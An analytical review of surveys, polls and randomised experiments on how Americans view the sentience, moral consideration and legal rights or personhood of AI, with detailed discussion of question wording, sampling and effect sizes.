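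Pauketat and colleagues speculated in 2023 that growing attention to the dangers of AI might reduce people's moral consideration for future AIs. They had found a significant rise in perceived threat, and small, non-significant falls in support for welfare standards and in the belief that sentient AI deserves respect. They worried that people might come to treat sentient AIs as they treat farmed animals, acknowledging some of their interests but denying them legal and social protection.

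The evidence for a trade-off between caution and moral concern is weak. The declines could be due to chance, and the index of concern for kinds of AI rose. The team also cited a 2021 correlation between caution about developing sentient AI and lower concern for future sentient AIs, but it held for only two forecasts, about how important AI welfare would be and how much advocacy AIs would need. In the same data, Pauketat and colleagues found that caution was unrelated to moral consideration of sentient AI in the present. Many respondents evidently want to avoid creating sentient AI but also to treat it well if someone creates it.

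### The 2024 and 2025 waves

The third main wave ran in November and December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. It had 1,099 respondents, by coincidence the same number as the 2023 supplement. The Sentience Institute's report, published in February 2026, mainly compares this wave with a second sample the institute recruited from the platform Prolific.

Belief that some AIs are already sentient barely changed between 2021 and 2024, although talking to a computer became commonplace in that time. In 2024, 17% said that some robots or AIs were already sentient, compared with 18.8% in 2023 and 18.1% in 2021. The drop since 2023 is well within the margin of error for the difference, which is just over 3 points. Answers on whether AI could ever be sentient were even steadier. In 2024, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% were not sure, all within 2 points of the 2021 figures.

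Pauketat and colleagues also report average scores for 2024 on the indices of moral consideration:

| Index | Number of questions | Average in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental capacities of current AIs | 4 | 45.6 out of 100 |
| Concern for kinds of AI | 11 | 2.94 out of 5 |
| Treatment of sentient AI | 6 | 3.98 out of 7 |
| Protective policies and activism | 9 | 3.81 out of 7 |

On the 7-point scales, 4 is the midpoint, so the average respondent was neutral about how people should treat sentient AI and leaned slightly against protective policies. These results look much less favourable than the 71% who agreed in 2023 that sentient AI deserves respect, partly because the treatment index averages the statement on respect with some much less popular ones, including the claim that the welfare of AIs is one of the most important social issues in the world. The "no opinion" answers, scored as 4, also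 pull the average towards the middle.

These scores are unweighted, unlike most of the results the institute published for 2021 and 2023. Weighting should make little difference in 2024, because the sample was already close to the census and most weights were near 1, but the 2021 sample needed much heavier correction. Comparing an unweighted 2024 score with a weighted 2021 score could therefore suggest a small change that did not happen.

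Pauketat and colleagues did not report a test of whether attitudes changed between 2023 and 2024. Their tests compare the two 2024 samples with each other. They chart the indices from 2021 to 2024 but warn readers to interpret the trends cautiously. They mention that support for a ban on developing sentient AI has grown, but they do not claim that concern for AI has risen or fallen since 2023. Version 3 of the public dataset includes the 2024 answers, so other researchers can test for a change. Until someone publishes that test, the significant increases in concern and mind perception apply only to the change from 2021 to 2023.

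The institute ran another wave and supplement in 2025. Pauketat mentioned both in her January 2026 review but gave no results, and none appear to be public yet. The published AIMS series therefore ends in December 2024.

### Why the waves cannot isolate the effect of language models

To measure how ChatGPT affected public attitudes, a researcher would want to follow the same people from before its release and compare those who started using it with those who did not. In an invented example, future users' average score on the mind perception index rises 6 points, from 42 in 2021 to 48 in 2023, while the average for people who never use it rises 4 points, from 38 to 42. The 4-point rise presumably reflects news coverage and other influences on both groups, so the best estimate of the effect of using ChatGPT is the remaining 2 points. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise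 have changed at the same pace.

The only part of this calculation that AIMS provides is the overall change. It asks about experience with AI, and in 2024 only 29% of respondents said they had ever talked with a robot or AI, while 48% reported none of the experiences on a list that also included reading about AI ethics and discussing AI with friends. But each wave questions new people, so nobody can tell which 2021 respondents later became users. Comparing 2021 respondents who had talked to an AI with 2024 respondents who had does not help, since the people who sought out chatbots by 2021 were probably unusual enthusiasts and the later group was much broader.

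There may have been no suitable comparison group for measuring ChatGPT's effect, since people who never opened it still read about it. Many other events between the first two waves also bear on the question of machine minds. In 2022, before the LaMDA story broke, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, suggested on Twitter that large neural networks might already be "slightly conscious", and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, wrote in *The Economist* that they were making progress towards consciousness. Stable Diffusion, released the same year, let the public generate pictures from written descriptions. Respondents in 2023 reported reading and watching significantly more about AI than those in 2021, but the question covers films and comics as well as news, so the answers don't distinguish people who read articles on ChatGPT from science fiction fans.

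The researchers' methods also changed a little. Anthis and colleagues compare each sample with the census estimates they were trying to match, and the age targets differ noticeably. People aged 55 and over made up 45% of the target population for the 2021 wave and 39% for the 2023 wave. The United States did not become that much younger in two years, so the difference must come from how the team or its suppliers compiled the targets. If support for legal rights were, hypothetically, 20 points higher among adults under 55, the younger target alone would raise overall support by only 1.2 points, but that is more than twice the rise that AIMS recorded.

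The main difficulty is that AIMS has only one wave from before ChatGPT, and further waves will not solve this. With two or three earlier waves, researchers could have seen whether mind perception was already rising before 2022 and whether it sped up afterwards. A rise that began in 2015, driven by voice assistants and self-driving cars, would look the same in the AIMS data as one that began with ChatGPT's release.

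## One-off surveys and polls on AI rights and personhood

Other researchers have surveyed Americans about AI rights, usually only once. Two academic surveys, one in 2021 and one in 2024, asked people to assume, as AIMS does, that the AI could feel. About a third of their respondents would give such an AI personhood, civil rights or access to the courts. In June 2026 a commercial pollster asked registered voters about the legal status of AI, apparently without that assumption, and 11% chose rights or personhood.

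### Sentient AI among nine groups

Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, surveyed 1,061 American adults recruited through Prolific, using what the platform calls a representative sample. They asked about nine groups, including corporations, animals and people who will live more than a hundred years from now. They described sentient AI as "capable of feeling pleasure and pain, assuming its existence".

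Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system should protect the welfare of each group. They also judged which groups include "at least some 'persons'", insofar as the law should protect persons (personhood), and which "should have the right to bring a lawsuit in at least some possible cases" (legal standing). For both questions, they could reject, lean against, lean towards or accept each idea, or choose an answer such as "it depends". The percentages below combine "lean towards" and "accept" as a share of everyone who answered.

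| Group | Desired legal protection (0–100) | Includes some "persons" | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the respondent's country | 93.7 | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| People outside it | 67.8 | 80.2% | 71.3% |
| Unions | 67.7 | 74.6% | 82.2% |
| People of the next 100 years | 70.0 | 64.1% | 43.8% |
| People of the more distant future | 63.0 | 61.8% | 41.4% |
| The environment | 84.8 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
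| Corporations | 48.1 | 54.0% | 66.7% |
| Animals | 73.0 | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| Sentient AI | 50.0 | 33.4% | 34.9% |

Sentient AI ranked last on personhood and standing. On protection, it scored about two points above corporations and at least 13 points below every other group.

Respondents do not seem to have based legal status on the capacity to feel. More of them counted parts of the environment as persons than counted animals as persons, although animals feel pain and rivers do not. Martínez and Winter conclude that ordinary people, like current law, do not treat the capacity for pleasure and pain as enough for legal rights. Some respondents may also not have accepted that an AI could feel, and instead rated the software they knew.

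Some respondents clearly had trouble with the word "persons". About 9% did not endorse the idea that their own country's inhabitants include some persons, though hardly anyone can seriously doubt it. The 33% figure for sentient AI therefore includes error that does not come from sampling.

The protection rating is even harder to interpret. An average of 50 out of 100 could reflect moderate support or a lack of opinion, since 50 is the obvious answer for someone with no view. Respondents rated the current legal protection of sentient AI at 24, so they wanted about twice as much protection as they believed it had. Martínez and Winter suggest on this basis that people may consider AI more neglected than other neglected groups. Their conclusion depends on dividing the desired rating by the current one. By subtraction, respondents wanted 26 more points of protection for sentient AI, which ranks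 seventh of the nine groups, compared with 44 for the environment, 38 for people of the distant future and 32 for animals. A low current rating makes any increase look large as a ratio, and it is unclear what respondents had in mind when they rated the current protection of something that may not exist.

Martínez and Winter modelled their questions on two earlier surveys of law professors. Martínez and Tobia had found that just over 6% of more than 500 professors at leading American law schools counted some AIs as persons under the law, compared with 33% of lay people. Martínez and Winter attribute most of this gap to different understandings of personhood, because the professors and the public also differed strongly over other groups. Different wording may explain part of the gap, since the professors judged "artificially intelligent beings" and the public judged an AI that feels.

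Just over a third of 500 law professors from the English-speaking world saw a reasonable legal basis for giving a sentient AI standing to sue, and 35% of lay people thought it should be able to sue. The similarity could easily be a coincidence, because the professors were judging what existing law could support, while the lay people were judging what the law ought to allow.

### Rights and duties for an AI with experiences

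*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that put the same questions to 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers. The adults came from Prolific, which matched them to the population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation but not on education, and more than half had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers had published in leading machine-learning conferences and journals in 2022. Of the 9,407 who received an invitation, 6.2% took part. The invitation mentioned only that the survey was about AI, which reduces the risk that people with strong views on machine consciousness were more likely to volunteer. With such a low response rate, however, the participants could still differ considerably from their colleagues.

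Dreksler and colleagues used "subjective experience" to mean perceiving things, or feeling things such as pleasure and pain, from one's own viewpoint. The term is broader than sentience because it would include a machine that saw colours but never enjoyed or suffered anything.

Respondents had to assume they were confident that an AI had subjective experience, and then say how much they agreed that it should receive various kinds of treatment. The table combines "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree" responses. About 340 members of the public and 230 researchers answered these items. Random samples of those sizes would have margins of error of up to about 5 and 6.5 points, respectively.

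| An AI with subjective experience should | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all other beings well | 85% | 81% |
| Be held accountable for its actions | 77% | 74% |
| Be cared for and protected, like a pet | 55% | 48% |
| Have "computing rights", such as updates and access to energy | 49% | 35% |
| Be respected and treated the same as other people | 49% | 43% |
| Have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 57% |
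| Have some civil and political rights, such as citizenship or voting | 36% | 29% |
| Have autonomy, free from the control of others | 33% | 29% |

These shares look lower than the ones in AIMS partly because Dreksler and colleagues offered a neutral answer and kept "I don't know" in the total. Among the public, 48% agreed with legal protection from mistreatment and 28% disagreed. On the AIMS method, which leaves out people without a view, agreement would be 63%. Support for civil and political rights would rise to 43%, still short of a majority.

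The examples probably explain part of the public's support for "computing rights". The owner of any machine would want it to have updates, maintenance and a power supply, whether or not it had experiences, whereas the examples of civil rights, such as voting and signing contracts, would affect other people's lives. At least 13% of the public would treat an AI with subjective experience the same as other people but would not agree to give it even some civil and political rights, so many people evidently took "treated the same" to mean courtesy.

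People were much more willing to give an AI duties than rights. A legal person can have duties as well as rights, so the 77% who would hold an AI accountable for its actions may be endorsing a limited form of personhood without realising it. Some legal scholars want personhood for roughly this purpose. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have proposed an "Algorithmic Corporation", a legal form that would make it possible to identify an AI agent that causes harm and hold it accountable, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* (2026). Most respondents were probably thinking of something simpler, such as switching off a machine that misbehaves.

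Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups "for their own sake", which is close to the definition of moral consideration. Among the public, 91% agreed for animals and 91% for the environment, compared with 49% for corporations and 43% for AI with subjective experience. The AI researchers surveyed gave almost the same answers.

The level of support for corporations suggests that many people ignored the phrase "for their own sake". So does the fact that 22% of the public would protect the welfare of AI *without* subjective experience, which on most views has no welfare. The survey defined welfare to include rights and interests, so some respondents might have been thinking of property or contracts. Only 12% of the researchers would protect the welfare of such AI, perhaps because they think of it as the software they write.

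The researchers also differed from the public on three other matters:

- They were less likely to back computing rights. This difference only just survived the correction for multiple comparisons. The gap on legal protection, where the researchers appear more generous, is about twice its standard error and would not survive it.
- They were less likely to think that skilled work requires experience. For example, 68% of the public but 43% of researchers thought that an AI would need subjective experience to match a skilled human therapist, and 61% against 33% thought so of a judge. People who hold that view might infer that a chatbot which counsels them well must have feelings.
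- They put the chance that AI will never have subjective experience at 10%, and the public put it at 25%. These are medians, the answers in the middle of each group.

The public and researchers agreed more closely about the present. The median member of the public gave a 5% chance that some AI already had subjective experience in 2024, and the median researcher gave 1%. Asked how confident they would need to be before giving an AI at least some moral consideration, the public's median answer was 67% and the researchers' was 65%. The typical respondent's estimate was far below that threshold, so the assumption in the rights questions is very important, because it removes a doubt that would otherwise decide people's answers.

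### Tool or legal person

By 2026 politicians and commentators were arguing about AI personhood. In the first weeks of the year, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter, a *Guardian* editorial called the debate ill-advised, and at the World Economic Forum in Davos the historian Yuval Noah Harari called for a global ban on AI personhood. A coalition of labour unions, faith groups and AI researchers demanded "No AI Personhood" in its Pro-Human AI Declaration. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that legal rights might stop humans from shutting down dangerous systems.

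The American polling company Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 people between 1 and 4 June for the news service The Center Square, which published the results in *Poll: Americans reject legal rights, 'personhood' for AI* (2026). The poll covered many political subjects. Among registered voters, 77% said that AI should always be treated as a tool controlled by humans, 11% thought that advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12% were not sure. Support was the same among Democrats and Republicans.

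Chance cannot explain a figure as low as 11%, since the margin of error at that level is about 1.2 points for a random sample of 2,585. The words "always" and "eventually" made the question cover future AI as well, and 77% still chose the "tool" option, so voters were not rejecting rights merely because present-day AI is too primitive.

However, the "tool" answer combines the idea that AI has no claim to rights with the idea that humans should stay in control of it. Human control is popular by itself. In a later poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the Noble poll itself, 45% of voters said there was too little regulation of AI and 13% said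 too much, according to The Center Square's *Voters Split on Whether There's Enough AI Regulation, New Poll Finds* (2026). A voter worried about losing control of AI might choose "tool" for safety reasons, whatever they thought about AI suffering.

### Why 11% and 38% need not conflict

In the 2023 wave of AIMS, 37.7% supported legal rights for sentient AI, 27 points above the Noble figure. The questions differ in six ways, and earlier data allow rough estimates of how much some of these differences affect the results.

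The simplest difference is that Noble includes people without an opinion in its percentages and AIMS does not. Including them lowers AIMS support to about 32% in the 2021 data, leaving a like-for-like gap of about 21 points. Of the six effects, only this one can be measured directly from existing data.

A second difference is that AIMS specifies a sentient AI, while the answers that The Center Square reports do not mention feeling. Dreksler and colleagues provide the best available measure of how much this omission might matter, because they asked the same people about AI with and without subjective experience. Support for protecting the AI's welfare was 43% with subjective experience and 22% without it. If support for legal rights also halved, the 32% in AIMS would become 16%. If it fell by the same 21 points, it would become 11%, which matches the Noble result.

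That exact match is partly luck, because welfare is not the same as rights, and an AI that definitely has no experiences is a harder case than the "advanced AI" in the Noble poll, which some voters may have imagined as having feelings. Respondents also judged the two kinds of AI in the same list, which encouraged them to contrast the two, so the 21-point drop is better read as an upper estimate. Experiments that describe the AI differently to different groups give a cleaner test.

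Noble's respondents also had to choose between rights and an attractive alternative, whereas AIMS respondents can "somewhat agree" with legal rights for a sentient AI without giving anything up. Someone who thinks that a machine able to suffer should have a legal right not to be tortured, but that humans must be able to switch it off, would count as a supporter in AIMS. The same person might pick the tool in the Noble poll, because it is the only answer that mentions human control.

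The survey by Dreksler and colleagues shows that real people hold views like his. At least 16% of their public sample agreed with legal protection for an AI with subjective experience but did not agree that it should be free from the control of others. Much of the support for rights was also weak. Of the 36% who backed civil and political rights, two-thirds only "somewhat" agreed, and just 12% of the whole sample agreed strongly. If only convinced supporters choose rights when forced to pick between two positions, the result could be near 11% even for an AI that everybody accepts can feel. A forced choice would also remove any support in AIMS that comes from a habit of agreeing with statements, because respondents would no longer have a single statement to agree with. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for AI rights.

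Noble asked about personhood as well as rights, which may have put off voters who take "person" to mean "human being". Mike Noble, the polling company's founder, explained the result by saying that AI would not soon "basically be considered humans". The academic evidence suggests that adding personhood makes only a small difference, at least for sentient AI. In 2021, 33% of Martínez and Winter's respondents accepted personhood and 35% accepted standing, almost the same as the 32% of all AIMS respondents who backed legal rights that year. But Martínez and Winter only asked whether sentient AIs include "at least some" persons, which is an easy claim to accept.

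The Center Square writes "legal rights or personhood" in its summary of the poll but "legal rights and personhood" when it quotes the answer. The difference matters because a voter who wanted a few legal rights for AI but not personhood could choose the option if it used "or", and would have to pick "tool" or "not sure" if it used "and".

The populations also differ, since AIMS samples all adults and Noble reported on registered voters, but this probably explains little of the gap. Even if three in ten adults were unregistered and supported AI rights at the same rate as the under-30s, the poll's most supportive age group at 21%, support among all adults would be 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 21, or 14%. That is only 3 points above the 11% among registered voters.

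Finally, three years passed between the 2023 AIMS wave and the Noble poll. Opinion could have hardened as AI agents spread and personhood became a political slogan. The later Associated Press and NORC poll found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast. But on legal rights, AIMS recorded a change of only half a point between 2021 and 2023. No published series tracks the same question up to 2026, so the effect of time cannot be estimated reliably.

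The largest estimates of these effects add up to far more than the gap. Either leaving out sentience or forcing a choice could account for nearly all of it, so the two figures are not evidence that public support collapsed. They also do not show which difference in wording mattered most. A pollster could find out by randomly dividing one sample into four groups, with or without the word "sentient", and with either an agree-disagree scale or the choice against "tool". A sample of 2,585 would put about 646 people in each group, enough to detect differences of the size these data suggest.

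Until someone runs that test, the best figure to use depends on the purpose. For a politician thinking of proposing AI rights now, the 11% is probably the better guide, because opponents would certainly describe AI as a tool and the politician could not base the bill on the assumption that any AI can feel. It is a poor guide to how people would react to a machine that most of them believed could suffer. The academic surveys are a better guide to that, though their figures may be too low, since Pauketat and colleagues found signs in 2024 that Prolific samples express less moral concern for AI than other samples do.

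### Beyond the American public

All the surveys of the general public described so far questioned Americans. Martínez and Winter cite earlier studies in which only a minority of people in the United States, Japan, China and Thailand favoured any kind of legal rights for robots. Because those studies asked about robots, they do not show how people in Asia would respond to an AI that they had to assume could feel. "A minority" could also mean 10% in one country and 45% in another, so the description may hide large differences between countries.

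The AI researchers whom Dreksler and colleagues surveyed were more international. About 45% lived in North America, 33% in Europe and 18% in Asia, and nearly half had been born in Asia. Their support for civil and political rights, at 29%, was slightly lower than the American public's. But all of them worked on AI, 85% were men and most were under 36, so they are not representative of people in their home countries.

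A proper comparison would ask nationally representative samples in several countries the same questions in the same months. It would show whether the level of American support for rights or personhood for sentient AI, about a third, is typical or reflects something particular, such as the long American argument about the legal rights of corporations. Translation would complicate the comparison. A German questionnaire could use *juristische Person*, the ordinary legal term for entities such as companies, which few people would take to mean a human being. Support for AI personhood might then be higher in Germany than in the United States even if people in the two countries held the same views.

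## Experiments that vary the wording, the AI or the arguments

Several research teams have deliberately changed the wording of a question, changed the AI it describes, or given people an argument before asking for their opinion. The most reliable way to test the effect of such a change is a randomised experiment, in which researchers assign people to different versions by chance. The groups are then alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than luck would produce, the version they saw is the likely cause.

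### Adding the word "sentient"

The 2023 AIMS survey included ten statements in two forms, one about "sentient robots/AIs" and one about "robots/AIs" in general. The table shows the percentage of people with an opinion who agreed with each form (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*).

| Statement | All AIs | Sentient AIs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
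| Damaging them without their consent is wrong | 46.2% | 65.1% | 18.9 |
| Torturing them is wrong | 60.7% | 76.4% | 15.7 |
| Reprogramming them without their consent is wrong | 29.7% | 45.2% | 15.5 |
| They deserve respect | 55.7% | 71.1% | 15.4 |
| Welfare standards should protect them | 42.9% | 57.5% | 14.6 |
| They should have legal rights | 26.8% | 37.7% | 10.9 |
| Institutions should fund research that protects them | 41.8% | 52.0% | 10.2 |
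| They belong in the moral circle | 36.2% | 44.6% | 8.4 |
| I would consider demonstrating against their mistreatment | 29.3% | 35.6% | 6.3 |
| I support campaigns against their exploitation | 53.0% | 55.8% | 2.8 |

Agreement was higher for sentient AIs on every statement, by an average of 12 points. The difference was statistically significant for every statement except the one about campaigns against exploitation.

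However, this was not a randomised experiment. The main wave asked about sentient AIs, and the supplement asked other people about AIs in general some weeks later. Answers to three questions worded the same in both rounds suggest that people in the supplement, which focused on the risks of AI, were warier. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 61.5% in the main wave and 69.5% in the supplement, and support for two related bans was about 5 points higher in the supplement. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points.

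An 8-point difference can therefore appear between these two samples without any change of wording. If the supplement reduced sympathy for AI by the same amount, the word "sentient" added about 3 points to support for legal rights and about 11 to the belief that damaging an AI is wrong. That correction is probably too large, because people can oppose creating sentient AI without wishing it any harm. On a statement about moral concern that was worded identically in both surveys, 29.8% in the supplement agreed that the welfare of AIs is one of the most important social issues in the world, compared with 30.3% in the 2021 wave. The effect of the word "sentient" on support for legal rights is probably between 3 and 11 points, towards the upper end.

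The differences between the statements are more trustworthy than the average, because general wariness would not easily produce a gap of 19 points on damage and 3 on campaigns. People may see damaging or reprogramming a machine without feelings as an ordinary thing to do to property, and so need to know that it can feel before they see a wrong. This may be a better explanation than that "exploitation" already implies a victim and "sentient" therefore adds little, since "torturing" implies a victim just as strongly and the gap there was nearly 16 points.

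The general form does not say that the AIs lack feelings. AIMS counts copies of human brains as AIs, and some respondents will have imagined something that could suffer. The comparison therefore measures the effect of mentioning sentience, which is probably smaller than the effect of believing that an AI is sentient.

The figure for legal rights is also relevant to the gap between AIMS and the Noble poll. If as many people had no opinion in the supplement as in 2021, 26.8% agreement means that about 23% of all respondents supported legal rights for AIs in general. That is still about twice the Noble figure of 11%. Leaving out sentience would then explain less than half of the gap, which makes the forced choice between rights and "tool" a more likely cause.

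### Arguments for AI rights

Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, tested whether short messages could change people's views. They asked 1,270 Americans, recruited through Amazon's paid online task marketplace, Mechanical Turk, how far they agreed with 11 possible rights for future AIs or robots. Each participant then read one of four messages, chosen at random, and judged the 11 rights again. The questions did not say that the AI could feel anything.

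The team scored answers from −2 for "strongly disagree" to +2 for "strongly agree", with 0 for "neither agree nor disagree". These are the average scores across all four messages:

| Right | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruel treatment and punishment | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Free choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 |
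| Payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| A nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Entering contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 |
| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 |
| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |

Participants accepted only one right, protection from cruelty, and only slightly, since +0.17 is closer to neutral than to "somewhat agree". They may not have been thinking of the AI's own interests. Lima and colleagues took this right from the legal scholar Kate Darling, who argues, following Kant on animals, that people who are cruel to lifelike robots may become cruel to one another.

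The messages moved opinion on the other ten rights towards support, but no average crossed from disagreement to agreement. Of the participants who opposed AI rights overall at the start, about one in six supported them overall at the end.

The effects of the four messages differed considerably. The table gives each effect as Hedges' g, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary.

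| Message | Content | People | Effect (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human | Examples of non-humans with legal rights, such as companies and New Zealand's Whanganui River | 306 | 0.44 |
| Descriptive | An explanation that legal personhood is not only for natural beings | 296 | 0.28 |
| Normative | Scholars disagree about what a legal person must be like | 286 | 0.14 |
| Human | Women, slaves and children have had fewer rights than other people | 382 | 0.13 |

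The best message raised the average score by 0.41, less than half the distance from "somewhat disagree" to "neither agree nor disagree". Scores rose most for the rights to sue, enter contracts and hold assets, by 0.5 to 0.6 each. The message told participants that companies can sue and make contracts, so it may have taught them what a legal person is, and that rights are more flexible than they had thought, without making them any more concerned about AI.

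Every participant read a message, so the study had no group that answered the questions twice without reading one. Some people may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Lima and colleagues think this problem was small, partly because the scores consistently rose. But they acknowledge that all four messages leaned towards AI rights, and people trying to please the researchers would also have consistently raised their scores.

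Comparing the messages with one another partly solves this problem. Even if the whole effect of the weakest message, 0.13, came from answering twice or trying to please, the non-human message had an additional effect of about 0.3. That comparison depends on random assignment, and the group sizes raise a slight doubt about it. If each message was equally likely, groups as uneven as 286 and 382 would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand studies. The team excluded people who repeatedly failed a comprehension question about their message, so groups with harder questions may have lost more people.

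The wording of the rights mattered almost as much as the best message. The researchers randomly varied whether each statement used the word "right", made the AI the subject of the sentence or mentioned it only indirectly. Before reading any message, people favoured the statement that valid contracts can have robots as parties over the other two versions of that right by at least 0.46 standard deviations. Statements that robots should have a "right" against cruel treatment scored at least 0.39 lower than the alternatives. Many participants seem to have accepted a duty not to be cruel to robots but resisted the idea that a robot could hold a claim against them. Indirect wording did not always help. "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots" was less popular than the other versions of the right to life, perhaps because it states what people would have to give up.

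Mechanical Turk users were younger and more educated than the population, so Lima and colleagues repeated the study with 164 people recruited by the survey company Qualtrics to match the country on gender, age and region. The two samples ranked the 11 rights similarly by support, with a rank correlation of 0.86 before the messages and 0.66 after them (1 would mean an identical order). The comparison supports the ranking but is much weaker evidence of the level of support, because the two questionnaires looked different and the team did not compare the averages. With only about 41 people per message, the Qualtrics sample is too small to confirm which message worked best.

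### Changing the AI

Other experiments keep the question the same and change the AI. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, ran a conjoint experiment, a method from market research. They showed 1,163 Americans from Prolific a series of paired descriptions of artificial beings and asked which it would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions varied at random on 11 features, including autonomy, intelligence, language, purpose and body. Each participant saw only seven of the features, to keep the tables readable. Because the features vary independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one contributes to the choice.

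All 11 features made people see harming an AI as more wrong. A human-like body and prosociality (expressing and recognising emotions, cooperating with humans and acting on moral judgements) had the largest effects. Some of these features have little to do with suffering. People were more protective of a cooperative AI, for example, although it is no more likely to feel pain than an uncooperative one.

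Participants had to choose one AI from each pair, even if they thought it perfectly acceptable to harm both, so the experiment can show which AIs people favour but not how many people care about any of them. Ladak and colleagues deliberately described behaviour rather than feelings, because some people think that an AI cannot feel. The result for emotional expression is therefore about an AI that acts as if it feels, and participants could decide for themselves whether it really felt anything.

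Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, gave participants a direct statement about feelings to separate sentience, which they define as the capacity to sense and feel, from autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. Stories about AI usually combine the two. A film robot that falls in love also tends to stop obeying orders, so an audience could be reacting to either.

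They began with three pilot studies of 374 people in total, to find out what the public means by the two words and to try out the descriptions. Four experiments followed, all with American adults from Prolific, and each participant took part in only one. Participants read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant":

- **Experiment 1 (254 people)** described Corion as autonomous or not. The autonomous Corion switches itself on when a cool breeze enters the room and decides to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. The other one stays off until somebody turns it on.
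- **Experiment 2 (256 people)** described Corion as sentient or not. The sentient Corion feels "intense pleasure" at the breeze and stays content for a long time afterwards, and the other one feels nothing.
- **Experiment 3 (741 people)** combined the descriptions, so that Corion had both capacities, only one of them or neither.
- **Experiment 4 (1,451 people)** repeated the third with a larger sample and without the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", in case the labels themselves had influenced people.

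All participants then read how Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. They responded to six statements about how people should treat AIs, such as that AIs deserve respect. These statements are probably familiar from AIMS. Participants also responded to three statements about whether considerations of justice apply to AIs and three about whether AI may be harmful.

The next table gives the effects as Cohen's d, which is almost the same measure as Hedges' g. An effect of 0.3 would turn an even split of opinion into roughly 62 to 38. For the last two experiments, the values come from the published F statistics, using the approximation d = 2 × √(F ÷ degrees of freedom). For example, the effect of sentience on the treatment statements in Experiment 3 is 2 × √(30.91 ÷ 737), or 0.41.

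| Experiment | Capacity described | Treatment of AIs | Justice for AIs | Perceived harm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomy | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 2 | Sentience | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 3 | Autonomy | 0.22 | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.24 |
| 3 | Sentience | 0.41 | 0.26 | No significant effect |
| 4 | Autonomy | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 4 | Sentience | 0.28 | 0.24 | No significant effect |

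Both capacities modestly increased moral consideration. In Experiment 2, people who read that Corion was sentient rated its sentience at 69 out of 100 on average, compared with 6 among those who read that it was not. Despite this large difference, their agreement with the treatment statements was only about a third of a point higher on a scale from 1 to 7.

Either people care less about sentience than their answers in AIMS suggest, or the statements were too general to measure how much they care. The statements were about "robots/AIs" as a whole, so a participant could believe that Corion feels pleasure and see no reason to change their mind about factory robots. A question about how people should treat Corion would have distinguished between these explanations, and would probably have shown a larger effect.

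In Experiment 4, moral consideration was lowest when Corion had neither autonomy nor sentience. The team had predicted that it would be highest when Corion had both, but the results did not support this. Having one of the two seems to be enough for much of the effect.

Autonomy increased the perceived harm from AI in all three experiments that varied it, although the effect in the largest was small. Sentience increased it only in Experiment 2, which did not specify whether Corion was autonomous. Participants who read that Corion was sentient rated its autonomy 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who read that it had no feelings. They apparently assumed that a machine with feelings would also be autonomous. When Experiments 3 and 4 specified both capacities, the effect of sentience on perceived harm disappeared. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that this assumption explains the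 result in Experiment 2, though they also note that they ran Experiment 3 after ChatGPT had changed the news about AI. Neither capacity had a consistent effect on support for bans on advanced AI.

This confusion between feelings and independence affects AIMS too. Respondents who read "sentient robots/AIs" may picture a machine with its own goals, which may explain some of the extra support for sentient AIs.

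When the team pooled all four experiments, the average effect was 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy, a statistically significant difference. But these averages cover seven outcomes, including how autonomous, sentient and mentally capable people thought Corion was. A text that describes Corion's moods will have a large effect on whether people think it has moods. The results were consistent when the ratings of autonomy and sentience were left out, but the remaining scale of mental capacities still included questions about feelings.

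For moral consideration alone, the advantage of sentience is much smaller. The average effect on the treatment statements, weighted by experiment size, is about 0.32 for sentience and 0.26 for autonomy, a difference that chance could easily produce. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience increased moral consideration more than autonomy did, but the evidence for this difference is weak.

### Answers given minutes after reading

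These experiments measured opinion almost immediately after the intervention. Lima's participants spent an average of 98 seconds on their message, and half finished the survey in under six minutes. Pauketat's participants answered the questions about AI right after the scenario about Corion's bad day at work. Neither study reports a later follow-up with the same people.

An immediate effect can mean that a text has changed people's opinions, or only that it has brought a consideration to mind. In a hypothetical study, 30% of people support a right for AI before reading a message and 42% do just afterwards. If support is 40% a month later, the message has persuaded people. If it has fallen to 31%, the message worked like a reminder. The two outcomes would look the same in a study that stops after six minutes.

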